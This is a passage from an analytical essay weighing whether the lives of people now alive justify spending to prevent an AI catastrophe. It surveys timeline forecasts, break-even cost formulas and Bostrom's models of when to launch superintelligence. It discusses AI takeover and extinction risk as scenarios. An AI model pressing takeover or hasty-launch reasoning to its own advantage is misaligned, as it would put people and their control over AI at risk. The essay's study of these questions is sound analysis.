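A takeover need not kill everyone either. Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that about half of the people now living would die if AI took over, and that the chance of human extinction within the following 300 years would be about 25 per cent. If the last humans died two centuries after a takeover in 2030, nobody alive today would be among them. Warnings can be unclear about whether they mean extinction or a loss of control. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recently said he feared that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.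 An OpenAI employee known as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of power.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. All of the forecasters expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* to arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This matters because the forecasters want an industry-wide pause, which would delay both milestones without showing that their reasoning was wrong.

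Other forecasters give much later dates for a similar-sounding event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. Panelists predicted whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so when. The experts' median year for that agreement was 2050, but AGI could exist for some time before most of the panel agrees that it does.

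In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute also asks how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. This is much closer to what is needed for step 1, although such a catastrophe could leave nearly nine in ten people alive.

A survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023 shows most clearly how much the choice of event matters. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047. For the full automation of all human occupations, it did not reach 50 per cent until 2116, 69 years later, although the two events might be expected to happen at about the same time. If a catastrophe came immediately after the first date, about 72 per cent of the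 people living then would be people who are alive today. Almost none would be if it came immediately after the second, since anyone alive today would by then be about 90 or older.

Individual forecasters differ almost as widely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI. Amodei said AI might resemble a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Forethought uses Erdil as an example of long timelines, yet about three-quarters of the people who will be alive in 2045 are already alive.

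| Forecaster | Event | Date | Share of that year's population already alive in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human AI researchers | 2027 | about 98% |
| Forethought, on Erdil | AI can do all remote work | 2045 | about 75% |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | about 72% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | 69% |
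| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | a few per cent |

The shares are for a catastrophe in the same year as the milestone, which is the most favourable assumption for step 2. If AGI arrived in 2050 and a catastrophe followed ten years later, people alive today would make up about 58 per cent of the population. With a delay of twenty years they would make up slightly less than half, and step 2 would fail on a simple count. So the argument can hold with a median forecast of 2050 for AGI, but only if the catastrophe follows in less than twenty years.

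A median date also doesn't show how widely the possible dates are spread. Someone who thought a catastrophe equally likely in 2030, 2036, 2050 and 2100 should expect, on average, about 66 per cent of the population at the time to be people alive now. Including 2100 lowers the average, but the earlier dates keep it above half.

### Forecasts have moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates often enough to show how a delay affects the argument. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Progress then seemed to fall behind the scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (January 2026) reported that the group now expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence closer to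 2034. Kokotajlo had written that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

Press coverage of this revision was not very reliable. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers made substantial errors. Some attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was showing results from Lifland's estimates. The Guardian's headline said that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", but the revised forecast was for the arrival of a capability.

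Within months the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, a milestone called the *Automated Coder*. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed their forecasts partly because new models could complete longer programming tasks and because they now estimated that the length of those tasks was doubling more quickly. In August, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. From then on it based them on the fastest technically feasible progress.

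The November revision was much larger, moving Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

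This argument relies heavily on one report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI then published more detailed data on its own research and, according to Mother Jones, found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

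Many forecasts outside this group have also shortened. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in five to ten years. By May 2026 he expected it in about 2030, and by the autumn in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups, including AI researchers and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, and finds that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It argues that none of their forecasts is especially reliable.

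The past record doesn't show which way the next revision will go. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies in effect that forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and he finds that the gap is growing. Todd and Naam could both be right, because AI might be improving faster than most people predicted and still be far from replacing a research department.

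These revisions hardly matter for step 2, because each year of delay over the next decade lowers the share of the population who were already alive today by roughly one and a half percentage points. If a catastrophe expected in 2027 came in 2034 instead, the share would fall from about 98 to 89 per cent. The delay matters more to anyone who has set aside work on present harms for lack of time, since seven extra years may be enough to work on both those harms and the catastrophe. It can also damage the credibility of the people who gave the warning, as MacAskill feared.

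Step 2 would hold even if the forecast date kept slipping forever. If people always expected a catastrophe in four years, about 94 per cent of its expected victims would already be alive in any given year, even though the catastrophe never came. Since step 2 holds whether or not the danger is real, the argument depends almost entirely on step 1 and on whether the catastrophe is likely at all.

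## Do the lives of people now alive justify the cost of preventing a catastrophe?

Money spent on preventing an AI catastrophe could save lives in other ways. Even if most of the victims would be people now alive, spending the money on mosquito nets might save more people now alive. Step 1 of the short-timelines argument does not settle this, because it requires only that a catastrophe be "likely enough". A short formula shows roughly how likely a catastrophe must be to justify the spending, and when the answer depends on counting future people.

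### The break-even point

Suppose that a programme costs $C$ dollars and lowers the probability of extinction by $d$. If extinction would kill $N$ people now alive, the programme saves $d \times N$ of their lives in expectation. A charity that saves a life for $k$ dollars would save $C/k$ lives with the same money. The two do equally well when

$$d=\frac{C}{kN}$$

GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates that its top choices save a life for something like $3,000 to $5,500, so let $k$ be $5,000. Let $N$ be 8.2 billion, which is roughly how many of the people alive today will still be alive in 2028. A programme that costs $1 billion then breaks even at

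$$d=\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{5{,}000\times 8{,}200{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.000024$$

or about 0.0024 percentage points. The charity would save 200,000 people with the billion dollars, and 200,000 is 0.0024 per cent of 8.2 billion.

Whether any programme can do this depends on how large the risk of extinction is. If the risk is 10 per cent, the programme has to remove only about 1/4,100 of it. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, it has to remove about a quarter, which is a lot to expect from a research programme. If the risk is 0.001 per cent, removing all of it would save 82,000 lives in expectation, which is fewer than the charity would save.

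These thresholds don't change much with the date. For a catastrophe in 2050, when about 6.65 billion of today's people will still be alive, $d$ rises to 0.0030 percentage points. Discounting at 3 per cent a year raises the threshold by about a third for a catastrophe ten years away. Counting years of life instead of lives has a larger effect. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, put the world's average age at 38 and life expectancy at 70.5, so the average victim of sudden extinction would lose 32.5 years. A small child saved from malaria by a net might gain 60. On that basis the programme needs to lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. These thresholds include only money in $C$, but a programme that delays AI also delays whatever good AI would do.

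In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for $30 million. A later post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, calls a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk a "microdoom" and values it at 8,000 lives, or $40 million at $5,000 per life.

Alexander doubted that anyone was asking for $30 million to achieve so little. He thought nobody could reliably calculate probabilities that low, and that $30 million could probably achieve much more. Eli Lifland, the forecaster whom Yglesias had answered, was less sure. Paying $30 million for one chance in a million is the same rate as paying $3 billion for one in ten thousand, and somebody had recently proposed a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for a reduction of that size. Alexander's break-even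 rate is only three times the top of that range, and estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of three. Lifland also thought people have to estimate such small probabilities, since a day's work by an average safety researcher presumably lowers the risk by less than one in a million.

### Adding a weight for future people

Now let $F$ be the number of people who will live later only if humanity survives, and let $w$ be the weight that each of them gets compared with a person alive today. The break-even point becomes

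$$d=\frac{C}{k(N+wF)}$$

On a person-affecting view, $w$ is zero and nothing changes, but on an impersonal view it could be as high as 1. The table shows what happens if future people together count for ten times as much as everyone now alive, so $wF=10N$.

| Risk of extinction without the programme | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove, counting only people now alive | Share if future people count for ten times as much |
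|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/4,100 | 1/45,100 |
| 1% | 1/410 | 1/4,510 |
| 0.01% | 24% | 2.2% |
| 0.001% | more than all of it | 22% |

At a risk of 10 per cent, a programme that removes a thousandth of the risk is worth its cost with or without the extra weight, and one that removes a millionth is not worth it either way. The weight changes the result only for weak programmes that remove between 1/45,100 and 1/4,100 of the risk. At a risk of 0.001 per cent, a programme can be worth its cost only with the extra weight. A larger weight extends the range of disputed cases only towards smaller risks and weaker programmes.

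Alexander compares relieving poverty with preventing a nuclear war. The first option would certainly save a billion people from poverty, which he assumes is a tenth as bad as death. The second has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people. Both options are worth 100 million lives, so giving any weight to future people makes preventing the war the better choice.

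Karnofsky makes a similar distinction in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, on Cold Takes. He is convinced that AI deserves attention, mostly because he thinks the risk is very large and very neglected, and he would still be convinced using modest estimates of how many people it affects. He is less convinced that people should work on very small extinction risks.

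This affects step 5 of the short-timelines argument. Two people who agree that the risk is 10 per cent will usually agree about the programme, whatever they think of future generations. If they put the risk at 0.001 per cent, their views on future generations may lead them to disagree about the programme, even though they agree on the probability and the date.

Even people who set $w$ at 1 disagree about how large $wF$ should be. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog considers a world in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century. If that risk is 10 per cent, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a tenth of a century of human life. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century, whatever the level of risk, because a more dangerous world also has a shorter future to protect. That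 is much less than longtermists usually claim, but ten centuries with 9 billion people would still contain 9,000 billion years of life, more than thirty times what people alive today have left. If the danger passes after this century, the expected future is far longer, and the value of removing this century's risk is no longer limited to one century.

The charity's side of the comparison may also include future people. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, point out that the usual argument assumes humanity would eventually recover from a disaster that left survivors, and that recovery depends on how many children people choose to have. If the population does not recover fully, saving a child from malaria also adds descendants who would otherwise never exist. In the extreme case where each life saved adds $F/N$ later people, both sides grow by the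 same factor, so $w$ cancels out and giving weight to future people provides no special reason to work on preventing extinction.

### What the American government would pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply a more generous test. They ask whether preventing catastrophes would pass the cost-benefit analysis that the US government already uses for road safety and pollution. This analysis puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on surveys and the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. If people will pay $700 on average to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 of them would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about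 $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley count any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe. They take their probabilities for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

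They then propose a set of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. The benefit comes from a chain of deliberately cautious steps:

1. The measures lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe kills at least 5 of the world's 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
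3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefits of the measures therefore comfortably exceed the costs. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think that a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. On a stricter standard, which values a year of healthy life at $100,000, the benefits in the cautious calculation are $412 billion, only just more than the costs. At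 the older American benchmark of $50,000, they would be half that.

The calculation supports spending on AI safety less directly than it seems to. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest is for pandemics, and they say those measures would be worth the money even if they prevented only pandemics about as bad as COVID-19. The AI work needs its own justification, but a small reduction in risk would be enough. If lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion of AI work breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0016 points. That is roughly 1/700 of the risk from AI in a decade, based on Ord's figure.

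If the whole package lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 5 million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, which is sixteen times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life. To match those charities, the package would have to lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points, but Shulman and Thornley put the total risk for the decade at only 1.85%.

Lifland objected to an earlier version of Shulman's argument for this reason. He thought that people who want to do the most good should compare a programme with the best opportunities anywhere in the world, and that the American government's willingness to pay is too low a standard. The disagreement comes from $k$, which is $7 million in one calculation and $5,000 in the other, a 1,400-fold difference. A government that spends its citizens' taxes on their own safety has a reason to use $7 million, while a donor who gives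 equal weight to an American and to a child in a poor country has a reason to use $5,000. So the choice of $k$ can introduce a moral weight even when nobody mentions future generations.

Shulman and Thornley's larger aim was to persuade longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that the longtermist case justifies too much. If losing the future is an overwhelming loss, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people now alive for tiny reductions in risk. Their examples are deep cuts to pensions and medical care, and underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject such measures but might accept a policy in their own interest. Shulman and Thornley think that policy would lower existential risk by nearly as much, since the most effective measures are also the ones that save present lives cheaply.

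They also expect later measures to achieve less because earlier ones have already removed part of the danger. Suppose a laboratory-made pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point if it is the only measure. If a detection system has already halved the second chance, the same research removes only a quarter of a point.

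The exception is what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", such as shelters for a few survivors. No estimate of the benefit to people now alive would justify their cost. Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend only as much on these goods as citizens are willing to pay because of their own moral beliefs. Five dollars a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year.

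### A share of national income

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, uses similar prices in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to estimate how much a whole country should spend. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. He values a life at $10 million, so people should pay at most $100,000 each to remove a 1 per cent risk of death completely. That is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over ten years, it comes to about 12 per cent of GDP a year, and over twenty years, about 6 per cent.

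No real programme would remove the risk completely, so Jones built a model in which people choose between consuming more now and having a better chance of living out their lives. In his baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Half of this risk would remain however much people spent, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In the model, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

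He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The average optimal spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP. About two-thirds of the runs justified spending at least 1 per cent, and 33 per cent justified spending nothing. These results give future people no weight. When Jones also counted one future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4 per cent, and the share of runs that justified no spending fell to 15 per cent. The runs that changed from no spending to some were those with small risks or ineffective spending, as expected from the break-even formula.

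The amounts seem too high on Jones's own figures. His baseline optimum of 15.8 per cent a year is more than the 12 per cent it would be worth paying to remove the *whole* risk. Each person in the model has about $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8 per cent for ten years costs about $88,000. This lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

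The likely cause is that the March 2025 draft measures the value of a life in years of consumption but treats ten years of income as a single unit. If both are in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The answer then depends even more on the size of the risk. If the risk is 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, with everything else the same, the corrected optimum is about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

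The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably too high as well. In the abstract of the book chapter version, Jones still claims that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most of the scenarios considered. That may be right for someone who expects a risk of several per cent, but the baseline risk of 1 per cent doesn't support it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give the exact right number.

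### Lifland's comparison, and what the estimates rest on

In August 2022, Lifland made his own comparison by estimating what each kind of work would cost per present life saved. He wanted to test arguments for existential risk work that didn't count future people. He suspected these were a little too convenient, since they led to the same conclusion about what to do whether future generations mattered fully or not at all.

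For AI, he started with an old guess from 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1 per cent. He assumed that the spending would last thirty years and that the 1 per cent was a share of the existing risk, which he took from Ord to be 10 per cent. So $3 billion would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and save 8 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $375 each. His figures per life saved were $1,000 for preventing pandemics and $1,250 for preventing nuclear war, compared with $4,500 for GiveWell's charities.

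Lifland concluded against the view he was testing, even though these numbers make AI safety twelve times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. He had two reasons. Campaigns for farm animals came out at $450 for the equivalent of a human life, nearly the same as AI safety, though that figure depends heavily on how much a chicken counts relative to a human. He also thought that many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. With that much uncertainty, a twelvefold lead is too small to justify putting existential risk first with any confidence, whereas counting future people would make the lead enormous.

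Alexander replied that no ordinary person would weigh their own family's survival against bigger cages for chickens. He also asked whether the estimate accounted for extinction ending all animal suffering, which might reverse the estimate's sign. He admitted that his view rested on an intuition that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland answered that introductions to the subject should then include this.

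In another reply, a writer of the 80,000 Hours newsletter accepted most of Lifland's conclusion but stressed that returns diminish. Removing the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion and the next one more than $100 billion. Counting only present lives, he thought reducing existential risk was a candidate for the top priority but not clearly the best one. He thought giving moderate weight to future people would make it the top priority, even without strong longtermism.

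Lewis had reached a less favourable estimate four years earlier. He assumed an extinction risk of only 1 per cent, spread evenly over the century, and estimated that preventing it would cost about $9,200 for each year of life saved among people already alive. At 32.5 years per person, that is about $300,000 a life. Lewis thought this compared poorly with the best global health charities but well with extra healthcare in rich countries. He concluded that people with person-affecting views should not dismiss the work.

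| Estimate | Starting risk | Assumed effect of spending | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, for AI | 10% | $3 billion removes 0.1 percentage points | $375 |
| Shulman and Thornley, for AI, pandemics and nuclear war | 1.85% over a decade | $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points | $80,000 |
| Lewis, for all extinction risks | 1% over a century | about $9,200 per year of life | about $300,000 |

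The highest figure is 800 times the lowest. The programmes and the lists of dangers differ, but the gap comes mainly from inputs that nobody has measured. The number of people alive comes from counting. Estimates of the cost of saving a life through charity rest partly on controlled trials of nets and medicines, and estimates of the value of a statistical life rest partly on wages and surveys, though both leave room for judgement. The starting risk is a guess. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that no catastrophe on this scale has ever happened, so there is no past frequency to work from. The share of the risk that a given sum would remove is an even weaker guess. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking the reader to imagine a thousand versions of our world and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That sounds modest, but there are no data to show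 whether it is closer to the truth than a sceptic's estimate of one in a hundred thousand.

Some figures that people quote as evidence that reducing risk is cheap are not estimates of its cost. Lifland's table gave $125 to $1,250 a life for existential risk work in general, based on the proposed fund he had cited against Alexander. A commenter pointed out that this was a price the fund would be willing to pay, which doesn't show that anyone could reduce risk at that price.

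Estimates that seem to count only people now alive can also include future people. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a post from 2026, uses deliberately sceptical assumptions and finds that one more safety researcher does as much good as donating $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. But its calculator includes about 90 billion people at stake, most of whom do not exist yet. If the value is proportional to the number of people, counting only those now alive reduces it to about $450,000 a year. That might still exceed what the researcher costs, but a small change in any of the guesses could erase the difference.

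Short timelines affect these sums in opposite ways. Another of Lifland's commenters noticed that he had applied a risk for the whole century to everyone alive in 2022, although many of them would die of other causes first. That error is large if the risk is spread over the century, but small if most of it falls in the next ten years. However, the $375 figure assumes thirty years of spending at $100 million a year. If the catastrophe could come in 2030, only about $400 million of the $3 billion would be spent in time, and spending the rest faster would not necessarily buy the same research.

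## What can still divide people who agree on the probability and the date?

A pause in AI development could save lives by giving researchers time to make AI safer. But people could die during the pause from diseases that advanced AI would have cured. Two people may expect the same catastrophe in the same year, with the same probability, and still disagree about how long to wait, because only one counts people who have not been born. They may also disagree about how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors, and about how much priority to give the worst off.

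### How long to delay AI

Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that haste might be in the interest of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people will go on dying every day if nobody builds superintelligence.

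His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He puts the average remaining life at 40 years, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, so the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Let $x$ be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

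$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

which means that $x$ must be below $1-40/1400$, or about 97 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on how much life the technology adds. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the condition would be $(1-x)\times 60>40$, and the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67 per cent.

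A commenter objected that almost nobody would find a 97 per cent risk acceptable. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that it leaves out fairness and people's dislike of such gambles. That is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it also means the most striking number in the paper is little help in deciding what to do.

### When waiting makes AI safer

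In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls over time. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 20 per cent risk becomes 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two. Meanwhile, some people die of ordinary causes and miss the benefits.

Let $m$ be the yearly death rate before the launch, $p$ the current risk, $k$ the rate at which it falls, and $L$ the 1,400 years that a successful launch offers. For each year of waiting, the average person loses $m(1-p)L$ years of expected life, because they may die before a launch that would have saved them. They gain $kpL$ years from the lower risk, plus the year they live through while waiting. The best time to launch is when the loss equals the gain, which happens when the risk has fallen to

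$$p^*=\frac{m-1/L}{m+k}$$

Bostrom sets $m$ at 1/40 for people with 40 years of life remaining. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, $k$ is about 0.105 and $p^*$ is 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent reaches that level in eight months, and one that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years. A risk that starts at 5 per cent is already below that level, so there is no reason to wait.

He then adds a 3 per cent discount rate on later years of life, and after that a better quality of life. The table gives some of his results for how long it is best to wait.

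| Risk at the start | Share of the risk removed each year | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, and life after the launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |
| 50% | 0% | none | never launch | none |
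| 95% | 0% | none | never launch | never launch |

Discounting matters much more here than it did for the deaths in a catastrophe in 2030, because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of expected life count as about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. The limit on acceptable risk in the simple choice between launching now and never launching therefore drops from 97 to 44 per cent. If two people care only about those now alive and agree that launching carries a 50 per cent risk that no research can reduce, the one who doesn't discount would launch today, while the one who discounts at 3 per cent would never launch.

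People may also care more about their first extra century than their tenth. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he adds this kind of preference to the assumptions in the last column, the best wait is 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 8.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. The risk at launch would still be 18 per cent in the first case and 21 per cent in the second.

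These waits are probably too short even for someone who accepts everything else in the model. A constant death rate of 1/40 a year gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. About 0.75 per cent of people currently die each year, not 2.5 per cent, although the rate among those now alive will rise as they age. The constant rate implies that 22 per cent of them will die within ten years, when the real figure is about 7 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait with realistic death rates is nearly ten years instead of eight months, by which time the risk would be about 7 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, it is still best to launch at once.

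Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on his numbers, and his practical advice depends more on when a pause happens than on how long it lasts. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, research removes 5 per cent of the risk a year for the five years before the system exists. It then removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the next year, before slowing down. If the risk is 20 per cent at the start, the best pause after the system is ready is about nine months. If people could also choose how fast to reach that point, the best policy would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting there early and pausing then.

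He explicitly considers only the interests of existing people and sets aside unusual questions such as whether digital minds have moral status. He also models the launch date as something one person can set, though nobody controls it. A real pause might come too early, drive development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

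Readers can easily miss these conditions. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted in the forum discussion that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible. Clark (2026) soon summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading leaves out the fact that the calculation counts only people now alive.

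### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" took the impersonal view and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He now summarises it as showing that even very long delays in technology can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, for example, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million of those years, and so would justify a delay of up to that long.

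A one-year delay shows the difference between the two views more clearly. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people. If successful AI would have prevented all these deaths, and we simply count present lives, a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers extinction risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have prevented half of the deaths, the delay would need to lower the risk by only half as much.

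The required reduction is much smaller for someone who also counts future people.

| Who counts | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 0.75 percentage points |
| Future people too, counting together for ten times as much as everyone now alive | 0.07 percentage points |
| Everyone born over the next million years, at 130 million births a year | 0.00005 percentage points |

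Suppose two people agree that launching in 2030 would carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that waiting until 2031 would lower it to 9.5 per cent. The delay would save about 41 million present lives in expectation and lose about 62 million. Someone who counts only those lives would oppose it, but someone who uses the second row of the table would put the benefit at about 450 million lives and support it. They would disagree about whether to wait despite agreeing on the probability, the date and the effect of the delay, so step 5 of the short-timelines argument is false in this case.

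Changing the date would not resolve their disagreement. If superintelligence became possible in 2050 instead of 2030, delaying it by a year would still mean about a year's deaths. The later date would even give someone who counts only people alive today a new reason to hurry, because many of them would die before 2050. This illustrates MacAskill's worry that concern for the living could produce accelerationists.

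Counting future people doesn't justify waiting for ever, since other dangers could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the danger that accumulates during a delay. If nuclear war, pandemics and all other dangers besides AI together had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by at least 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks, which fits Bostrom's later results.

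### Objections to counting only the living

The paper's critics mostly objected to its choice of whose interests to count, not to its arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom published the calculation for existing people but postponed the one for future generations, which might never be published. He thinks this lets Bostrom argue for haste while denying that he recommends it. He also notes that some of the results favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent. The table of waiting times shows that this is true only if safety research achieves almost nothing and nobody discounts, so it does not fairly represent the results as a whole.

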